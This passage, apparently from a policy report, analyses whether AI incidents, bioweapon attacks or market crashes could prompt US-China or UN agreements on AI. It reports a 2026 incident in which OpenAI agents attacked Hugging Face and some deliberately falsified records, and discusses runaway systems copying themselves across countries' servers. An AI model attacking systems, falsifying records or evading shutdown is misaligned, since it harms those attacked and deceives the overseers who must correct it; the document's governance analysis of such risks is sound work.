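In early November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. At the White House the next day, Trump said of super intelligence that "it may be too super" and announced the "joint guardrails", though he had previously insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting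 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that he expected China to be represented, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026). The summit itself is unlikely to produce an AI agreement. Months earlier, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw Miami mainly as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi.

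The governments have not published a definition of an AI incident. The proposal reported on 21 September covered only incidents that threaten national security. An attack on a company that hosts AI models, with limited loss of private data, might well fall below that threshold. The September statements omit this restriction, so the Hugging Face attack would count under their wording, but so might thousands of trivial failures. It is also unclear whether a government would have to call, how quickly it would have to do so, and who would answer. The 1986 nuclear notification convention settled most of these questions for nuclear accidents.

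A government also cannot pass on what it does not know. An international channel open in July would have carried no warning about OpenAI's agents before 20 July, because OpenAI had not yet made the connection. Such a channel would be useful in a case like this only if a domestic rule required companies to report quickly to their own government.

### Did the incidents cause the diplomacy?

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in Beijing two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack could not have prompted it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation on 19 May. At the time, the two governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep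 advanced models away from hackers and criminals (Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*).

The September date also seems to predate OpenAI's admission on 21 July. Reuters reported that same day, citing several sources, that the two countries would hold talks before Xi's visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials had almost certainly begun planning the talks earlier.

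The incident channel is a better candidate. The May announcement mentioned a dialogue but no channel, and the attack came between that announcement and the September channel. But the idea had already been proposed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which appeared before OpenAI's admission, discusses a proposal by the analyst Paul Triolo for a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. Brookings judged this too ambitious for the next phase of talks. The September channel has no published red lines and is much less than Triolo wanted, but it goes further than just an exchange of views. The attack may have helped make that possible.

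Officials have said little in public to support this reading. The sentences announcing the channel give no reason for it. Bessent has attributed the need for "new areas of risk management" to the general advance of AI, and Trump named no event when he worried that the technology may be "too super." The clearest link comes from Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who does not speak for the Chinese government. On 3 September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao cited the growing number of incidents with frontier systems as a reason that two years without official talks had been too long.

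The easing trade conflict explains much of the same record without any incident. Besides better communication on AI risks, the summits of May and September produced a framework for cutting tariffs on US$30 billion of goods and a trade truce until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China also had a pressing reason to keep relations warm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that it needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Beijing had a similar motive in earlier talks, which it treated largely as a way to stabilise relations, while Washington concentrated on security and the technology itself (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

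Commentators also disagree about Washington's motives. Chinese state media and analysts claimed that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings believes Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident in America's lead. Domestic pressure may also have mattered. KJZZ reports that Trump announced the guardrails while facing criticism over growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, but it does not blame AI for the outages.

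If the trade truce sustains the AI talks, they should falter when trade relations do, but if a real fear of runaway systems sustains them, they should continue through a dispute. The autumn offered only a weak test, because although the leaders still discussed AI three days after Washington announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, they kept the rest of their relationship going too. If the truce lapses in January and the incident channel opens anyway, that would be better evidence that the governments value the channel for its own sake.

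On present evidence, the incidents probably added urgency and some content to talks that would have happened anyway. Their influence is easier to see in the White House accord, whose controls closely match the July failures. This would resemble the response to Three Mile Island, which led to domestic reforms but no treaty.

### Both sides still want to develop AI quickly

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent showed the limits of the rapprochement when he told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

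Bessent justified his conclusion by claiming that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that America's best defence is for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier, although an American company's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. His reasoning fits the case in the two-state model where each state revises only its view of its rival and remains as tempted to race as before.

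Prominent Chinese advisers also oppose slowing AI development. On 30 November, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, published essays urging more caution. That week, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, replied that development matters more than anything else (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. These were advisers' opinions, not government policy, but Xi did not propose a slowdown in Shenzhen either.

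The same advisers left room for a different kind of agreement. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports have not stopped innovation. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. These ideas cover much of what the US government has asked of its own companies. An agreement to report incidents and test models would let both countries keep developing AI, just as the 1986 conventions let states keep their reactors. That makes it a plausible result of episodes like the one in July, and much more plausible than a limit on training.

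### A system that no state could shut down alone

A more serious incident could change this if no country could remedy it alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which states shut down a runaway AI system and then limit training. The order matters because governments would have to cooperate in an emergency before they had agreed on any long-term measures.

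If copies of a system were running on rented servers in many countries, each government could order the data centres on its own territory to switch them off, but a single surviving copy might be enough for the system to spread again. If ten governments had to act, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so in time, the chance that all ten would succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Even a powerful state with excellent engineers would depend on the slowest of the other governments. In July, by contrast, OpenAI could stop its own tests without any foreign government's help.

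A joint shutdown would also give governments information and contacts that a later treaty could use. To find the copies, they would need to know where the large computing clusters are and who rents them, and they would need much of the same information to check a limit on training. Officials who had spent a week exchanging this information would know whom to call and how far to trust the answers. The experience might also persuade officials in each country that their own developers could cause the next emergency.

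Even after cooperating to shut down an AI system, governments would still be far from agreeing to limit training. Success could make them complacent, because it would look like proof that emergency cooperation works. The easiest treaty to write would then cover notification and assistance but not training. Governments might also conclude that the system had been valuable as well as dangerous, and each might want a safer version before its rival had one. To choose limits instead, they would need to believe that they might not be able to stop the next system, and they would need a draft agreement ready to adopt.

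A request to switch off a data centre could also look like attempted sabotage to a rival whose banks or armed forces depend on it, particularly if the evidence came from a company in the country making the request. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, LaRoche called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" for cases like the OpenAI hacks, The Straits Times reported. In a faster-moving emergency, the two sides would also need a way to share technical evidence that the recipient could check for itself.

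### Would an episode that persuades come too late?

An incident serious enough to bring about limits on training might also be impossible to stop. Writing in a personal capacity on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the July attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

This worry depends on two severity thresholds, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose governments respond only to incidents of severity P or more, and nobody can contain incidents of severity C or more. Only incidents between P and C can then bring about an agreement in time. If doubling the severity threshold halves the number of incidents that reach it, the share of incidents at or above P that people can still contain is 1 − P/C. When C is ten times P, that share is 90 per cent. If P then doubles because officials have grown used to such news,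 and C halves because newer systems are harder to stop, the share falls to 60 per cent. If C is no higher than P, the share is zero.

Nobody knows where either threshold lies, but the July attack suggests how they may move. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators saw were easily noticed tests, and agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More capable systems might falsify records well enough to delay discovery, which would lower C. Wider access would also lower C, because a government that forbids new training runs still cannot recall an open-source model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

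Other evidence weakens the objection. The attack lasted days, involved hundreds of agents and reached a second company, yet OpenAI ended it, which shows that an incident can be alarming but far from uncontainable. Developers have also improved their monitoring in response, which could raise C if monitoring keeps pace with the models. The objection does not prove that a timely agreement is impossible, but it counts heavily against waiting for a worse incident, since a government cannot choose how severe it will be.

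Governments can move both thresholds before a worse incident happens. Agreed procedures for shutting down a system in several countries would raise C by saving time in an emergency. A draft treaty with an agreed trigger would lower P, because officials could adopt it after a smaller shock. The US-China dialogue is an obvious place to start on both, but neither government has published a shutdown procedure or a draft treaty.

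## Could a mass-casualty attack carried out with AI help lead to binding controls?

When the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, they were more worried about misuse by terrorists and criminals than about runaway systems. Misuse is an easier subject for rivals. Neither government wants a terrorist group to have a biological weapon, and neither would have to admit fault after an attack if no state had backed the attackers. An agreement against terrorists also does not require either country to slow its AI development, so neither would gain much by cheating.

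Members of the UN Security Council already discuss this danger. In February, speakers at the Council warned that Islamic State and its affiliates were using advanced AI, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc (2026), *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

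States that share an enemy can still disagree about a lot. Earlier that month, the Security Council was about to issue its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The statement would have no legal force, but Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over which groups to mention and how to describe new technology.

### Two resolutions after September 2001

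On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. The meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution required every state to criminalize the funding of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and help other countries' investigations. The Council asked governments to report on their progress within 90 days.

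Part of the text already existed. The offence of funding terrorism closely follows a 1999 treaty that had not yet come into force because too few states had ratified it. Governments had similarly made existing guidelines binding after Chernobyl, but this time the Security Council imposed the duty on every UN member at once.

Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, took longer. President George W. Bush proposed it in September 2003, and the Council adopted it on 28 April 2004. No attack with such weapons had just taken place. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces the concern behind the resolution to the attacks of September 2001 and to the discovery in 2003 that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had led a private network supplying nuclear technology.

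The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires states to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw their efforts, and to control the materials involved. A non-state actor is any person or organization acting in these matters without a state's lawful authority. This can include an ordinary company, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) point out in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

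Every state must therefore already forbid private individuals from making biological weapons, with or without AI. States that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention have also given up such weapons themselves. The ban Amodei proposed would be easy to support partly because it would prohibit little that is now legal. New obligations would have to concern the AI models. Resolution 1540 does not mention AI models, but it requires states to control technology that is on national control lists and could help someone make a weapon. A government that listed certain models could plausibly claim to be carrying out the resolution, though the resolution does not require it to list them.

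### Attacks and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons

States opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in January 1993. Members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, too late to influence the treaty's text. The attack had a clearer effect in Japan, which passed new laws on chemical weapons within weeks and ratified the convention that September. American supporters of the treaty could cite the attack too, but the Senate did not approve ratification until April 1997, after enough other countries had ratified to bring the convention into force.

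The Tokyo attack did little to start work on new international rules. According to Ahlström, the spread of these weapons to non-state actors reached the international agenda only after September 2001, although the attack had already shown why it mattered. One explanation is that the convention already required its parties to criminalize private use of chemical weapons, so diplomats could respond to the attack by urging countries to ratify it.

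The history of biological weapons is less encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any means of checking compliance, and in 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. That autumn, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The United States still opposed the protocol, and in December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The parties then suspended their conference for a year.

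The letters made individual attackers seem more dangerous, but they did not resolve the American objections to inspecting states. In November 2001 the Bush administration instead proposed that each country pass criminal laws against biological weapons work, which is much of what Resolution 1540 later required. States still have no independent body to inspect for biological weapons, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the convention must now also cover risks from AI.

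These cases suggest that a terrorist attack can quickly lead to binding agreements that require states to police private individuals. In none of them did an attack persuade a major power to accept inspections it had been resisting. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would require governments to control who uses dangerous models, but it would not limit which models the leading countries could train.

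### How the Security Council binds states without ratification

States don't need to ratify a Chapter VII resolution because, on joining the UN, they agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council first determines that something threatens international peace, then decides what states must do about it. A resolution passes if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it. The duties it creates override a state's obligations under other treaties.

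The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after Bush's speech, while the Chemical Weapons Convention required long negotiations and then took more than four years to go from signature to legal force.

Acting this quickly makes the resulting rules less legitimate. Before 2001 the Council had used Chapter VII on particular conflicts and crimes. With Resolutions 1373 and 1540, its 15 members in effect wrote general laws for all other states. The permanent members discussed the draft of 1540 among themselves for months before the elected members saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. India's delegate asked "who will monitor the monitors?", and Pakistan's worried that the mention of Chapter VII might be used to justify force. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. This may have reassured Pakistan, but it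 also means that a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

Ahlström doubts that the Security Council exceeded its powers merely by acting against a general danger. If Ahlström is right, the Council could pass a resolution on AI-assisted weapons without waiting for an attack. It is less certain that states would obey it. Only 59 of the UN's 191 members had reported on their compliance with Resolution 1540 by the deadline in October 2004, and 62 still had not done so two years after its adoption. Many of the states that did report cited laws they already had. The resolution set no clear penalty for ignoring it, and its committee began with no more than eight experts.

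Reporting has since improved. By late 2025, 185 members had submitted reports and eight had not, according to the United Nations. But a report is only a government's own account of its laws, and it took two decades to collect this many.

The present American government might accept a resolution like 1540, which created no global regulator and left each government to write and enforce its own laws. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council to share ways of building national expertise, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has called for global governance frameworks for AI, gene editing and synthetic biology because terrorists and others could misuse them (Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026)). He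 also opposed the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation in that speech, so China would probably resist any duty that helped the United States restrict Chinese access to technology.

### Did the model make the difference?

After an AI-assisted attack, a government that wanted controls on AI would immediately face the question of whether the attackers could have succeeded without it. They might have used a model to summarise papers they could have found with a search engine, or it might have guided them through steps they would otherwise have failed. After the September 2001 attacks, nobody had to prove that the hijackers had needed aircraft.

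The best public evidence on this comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone, without instructors or written procedures.

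The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps, though both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

With only nine people finishing, the trial could have missed a large effect. By a rough calculation, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if AI more than tripled the completion rate, from 6.6 per cent to a little over 20 per cent. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered novices slightly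 or more than doubled their chances.

An uplift of 1.4 would be worrying if thousands of people were trying, but it would not show whether AI made the difference in a single case. Suppose that AI never hinders anyone who would have succeeded alone. Then for every 100 novices who would succeed without AI, 140 would succeed with it, and 40 of those 140 (29 per cent) would owe their success to the model. Investigators who caught one of the 140 could not conclude that he had probably needed AI, because that would be true only if AI more than doubled the success rate. At the top of the trial's interval, the share who needed AI would be 62 per cent.

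Those figures describe models more than a year old, and a trial with the models of late 2026 might find a much larger effect. Developers have been more cautious than the trial's main result might seem to warrant. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added safeguards for high biological capability while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Amodei told the Security Council in September 2026 that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities in biology and publishes its risk reports. Such tests can cover newer models much sooner than an eight-week trial can, but developers run or commission most of them, and a model's good answers do not show that a beginner could act on them in a laboratory.

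An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin shows how uncertainty about AI's role can keep an incident from being escalated internationally. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested the case against proposed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The criteria call for escalating any case in which a model helped someone with a biological or chemical weapon, even if nobody was harmed. But the first step is to establish whether AI was a cause. Nobody had confirmed that it was, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the case did not pass that step.

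The evidence is also split between the developer, which may see a user asking for dangerous help but not what he does next, and the police, who may find a laboratory but know nothing about the conversation. If the attacker had downloaded a model and run it on his own computer, the developer would have no record of the conversation. Even with complete records, the public might blame the user rather than the model.

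### The controls that might follow

Some useful controls would not require proof that AI was decisive in the attack. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is legitimate and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. A binding rule would extend the checks to all suppliers, and it would work equally well against an attacker who had learned from textbooks. Smaller suppliers would complain about the cost, and countries with young biotechnology industries might suspect an attempt to hold them back. But the rule would resemble the controls on materials that Resolution 1540 already requires, and after a biological attack it might be the easiest measure to agree on. States could then reach a binding agreement that includes no new rule for AI.

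Access checks would apply directly to AI companies. A developer might have to keep records, report suspicious requests to the authorities, and verify users' identities before its model answered certain biological questions. Legitimate researchers would object to delays, and many people would object to having their questions logged. The largest companies could probably accept such rules, since they already monitor use and the checks would cost them less than a limit on training.

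Limits on open-weight models would be much harder to agree on. The weights are the numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and strip out its safeguards. Checks on hosted models are therefore of limited use if an equally capable model is free to download. But some of the most widely used open models are Chinese, and a country that allowed open releases while others banned them would gain users and influence abroad, so each state would again be tempted to cheat.

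Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue told the Security Council that his company had relied on a Chinese model during the July attack because it was less restricted than comparable American tools. He also said open-source models matter because they reduce the imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He was speaking of AI in general, but pharmaceutical companies and public health agencies could make a similar case for biological models.

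At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would go furthest, because a government could stop a company from releasing or perhaps even training a model. It is also closest to the regulation that the Trump administration opposes. An attack that killed many Americans might change the administration's position, but officials could choose screening and access checks first and claim that these had dealt with the problem.

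### Could the attack be too large?

An attack that caused a severe pandemic could lead to weaker rules than a smaller attack would, because the ministers, diplomats and scientists needed to negotiate a treaty would be busy with hospitals, vaccines and food supplies. AI development might meanwhile continue at nearly full speed, since much of it can be done on computers operated from home. Governments would also want AI to help find treatments, and would be reluctant to restrict it during the emergency.

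Past outbreaks give this argument some support. SARS killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and in 2005 states adopted a binding revision of the International Health Regulations that included a duty to report any case of the disease. COVID-19 killed millions, but governments took more than five years from its outbreak to adopt a pandemic agreement, in May 2025, and left a disputed annex for later. The larger disaster did not make states agree sooner. The comparison is not quite fair, because work on the revised regulations had begun in 1995 and the 2025 agreement dealt with harder questions, including how to share vaccines.

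Resolution 1373 is a possible counterexample, since the Security Council passed it while the United States was preparing for war. A Council resolution needs the attention of only a few people in each capital, so it could pass when governments are too overloaded to hold a conference of 190 states. In 2001, however, the hijackers were dead and the FBI had named them within three days. The source of an outbreak or attack can take much longer to identify. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and the FBI did not close its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters until 2010, when it blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

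If an engineered disease broke out, governments could be similarly unsure who had released it, and even less sure whether AI had helped. The Security Council adopted its first resolution on COVID-19 on 1 July 2020, nearly four months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The resolution mainly called for a ceasefire in armed conflicts, which no major power opposed, but the United States and China had spent much of that time arguing over whether it should mention the World Health Organization.

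## Could an AI-driven market crash or wave of job losses lead to international rules?

Finance already has international bodies with technical staff, on which both American and Chinese officials sit. AI mostly lacks such bodies. After an economic shock caused by AI, people who are used to writing common rules would handle the response. Those rules are rarely treaties, so a crash could change what banks do in dozens of countries without producing a binding agreement.

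### Trading failures, falling share prices and lost jobs

An "AI crash" can mean a market crash that AI systems cause by trading, or by giving many investors the same advice. It can also mean a collapse in the share prices of AI companies, which can happen without any AI system doing anything wrong. Job losses, unlike either kind of crash, build up over years.

The market turmoil of November 2026 was of the second kind. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent in a day after Democrats won the midterm elections and investors feared new obstacles to building data centres, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Analysts in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) also blamed upheaval at the chipmaker Nvidia and doubts about whether the industry's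 spending would pay off. The index recovered late in the month and ended it 3.8 per cent down (ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*). In this case the prospect of regulation helped cause the fall, rather than the fall prompting regulation.

A deeper collapse might do serious damage without looking like a failure of AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) described a scenario in which US share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters and British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank judged that British banks could withstand it. Its officials would treat such a crash as a problem of debt and overpriced shares, for which they already have rules.

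A market crash could even slow AI development without any agreement. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest data-centre companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. After a crash, frightened lenders would finance less construction. A crash might also lower the expected prize for winning, which would reduce the temptation to race in the two-state model. But share prices reflect expected profits, not military value, and a government that wanted AI for its armed forces could pay for the data centres itself.

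### How similar models could cause a crash

A crash caused by AI trading would probably start with firms that rely on the same few models, or on different models trained on the same data. A signal, such as a bad inflation figure or a false news report, would lead many of them to sell at once. As prices fell, lenders would demand more cash from investors who had borrowed to buy, forcing them to sell too. Dealers who would normally buy would then stop, because they could not tell whether the sellers knew something they didn't, and liquidity, the ability to sell without moving the price much, would disappear.

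An example with invented numbers shows how similar models can deepen a fall in prices. Suppose each 1 per cent fall triggers $2 billion of sales, and each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.25 per cent. Every fall then causes another half as large, so an initial drop of 2 per cent grows to 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4 per cent. If similar models raise the triggered sales to $3.2 billion, each fall is 0.8 times the last and the same initial drop grows to 10 per cent. If dealers then withdraw, so that $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.4 per cent, each fall is 1.28 times the last, and prices keep falling until someone halts trading or new buyers arrive.

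Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have used game theory to model this problem. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they find that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, namely borrowing, shortages of liquidity and a lack of transparency. One mechanism is that each firm has more reason to sell when it expects others to sell. They argue in VoxEU's *AI financial crises* that AI could also steady a market, depending on how severe the shock is and what objectives people have given the systems. But they warn that stress which once took days or weeks to unfold can now do so in minutes or hours.

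The British government bond market shows why the speed of selling matters. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold bonds over a month, and the market kept working. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold about half as many before the Bank of England intervened, but they did so within a week, roughly twice the pace, and the market broke down.

This danger still lies mostly in the future. As of July, the Bank of England found that trading firms used their more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance, not for fully autonomous trading. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported one early sign of change. Investment funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while comparable funds took more than a year.

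Regulators would struggle to see dangerous market correlations building up. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 and a few other places, lists such correlations among the main weaknesses AI could create (FSB, 2025). It also called them particularly difficult to monitor, partly for lack of data, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The Bank of England is helping to build Project Logos, a simulated market in which central banks can watch how AI agents behave as portfolio managers.

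Computer Weekly reported that the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has said officials are considering whether markets need something like a kill switch in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) doubts that switching off the AI would work as well as suspending trading does. Firms may be unable to function without their AI systems, so a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents.

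Even a very large crash of this kind would be hard to blame on AI. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) write that AI "does not appear to pose fundamental threats to financial stability" but interacts with existing vulnerabilities. If they are right, investigators would find that AI was one cause among several, alongside the excessive borrowing and nervous dealers found after many earlier crashes.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

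The nearest precedent, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, involved simple trading programs rather than modern AI. By 2.30 that afternoon in New York, the Dow Jones index of large American companies had fallen about 2.5 per cent amid worries over Greek debt. At 2.32 a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

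That rule was flawed because volume could rise without any lasting buyers appearing. High-frequency traders, who buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If trading rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, for example, the program's target would rise from 1,800 to 5,400. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49 per cent of the volume, but increased their own holdings by only about 200.

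At 2.45 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. At its lowest, the Dow was 998.5 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. It regained almost two-thirds of that by the end of the day. The sharpest price swings lasted little more than half an hour.

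Staff at the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, took nearly five months to publish an explanation, which centred on the fund company's sale in an already nervous market. The exchange's owner objected that the order made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in those futures. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues analysed the trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders had worsened the crash but not caused it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. Researchers still disagree about how much difference his orders made.

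Regulators acted long before the argument about the cause ended. They could do this because a trading halt works whether the seller is careless or dishonest. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for large companies' shares that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, and in 2013 price limits began to replace the pauses. The United States could change the rules of its own exchanges without a treaty, and although one of the people accused lived abroad, it could extradite him under existing law. Regulators could probably deal with a brief crash caused by AI in much the same way.

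### Why banking crises lead to committees

Longer crises bring regulators together across borders. On 26 June 1974, West German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. The working day had ended in Germany but barely begun in New York, so banks that had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks did not receive the dollars it owed them. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the main industrial countries had set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

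The committee cannot make law. In 1975 its members agreed how to divide responsibility for supervising banks that operate abroad. In 1988 they agreed on a minimum amount of capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted that standard. The specific weakness that Herstatt had exposed took longer to fix. Large banks did not start using a common system that completes both halves of a currency trade together until 2002.

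The global crisis of 2008 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the leaders of the G20 met for the first time. In April 2009 they created the FSB out of a weaker forum, and by the end of 2010 the Basel Committee had published new standards, Basel III. These raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5 per cent, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank with $100 billion of such assets would need $7 billion of this capital, up from $2 billion. Neither the FSB's charter nor Basel III is legally binding on states.

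Economic crises have sometimes led to treaties. In 2012, during the euro crisis, governments signed one treaty creating a fund that could lend up to €500 billion to members in trouble and another tightening limits on their budgets. Those governments wanted enforceable promises in return for lending one another public money, and they also shared a currency and a court. An AI crash would not create similar ties between the United States and China.

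Regulators have practical reasons to prefer soft law. Central banks and supervisors can agree on a standard among themselves, while a treaty involves foreign ministries and usually parliaments. They can also revise a standard when banks find a way around it, and each country can fit it into its existing laws. However, this flexibility leads to uneven compliance. The Basel Committee settled the last parts of Basel III in 2017, but American regulators did not propose rules to implement them until 2023, and they began rewriting the proposal after banks objected.

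The FSB has already begun to treat AI in this way, without waiting for a crash. On 15 October 2026 it published guidance for financial firms, with 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly (FSB's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies*). According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version strengthens the June draft's advice on agents with changes such as asking firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The CNA report mentions the attack on Hugging Face as background, but the FSB attributed the changes to responses to its draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks involved. The attack may have added weight to the advice without being its cause.

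### How much does legal form matter?

This history is evidence against a market crash leading to a binding agreement, because governments have often used an alternative that their experts like.

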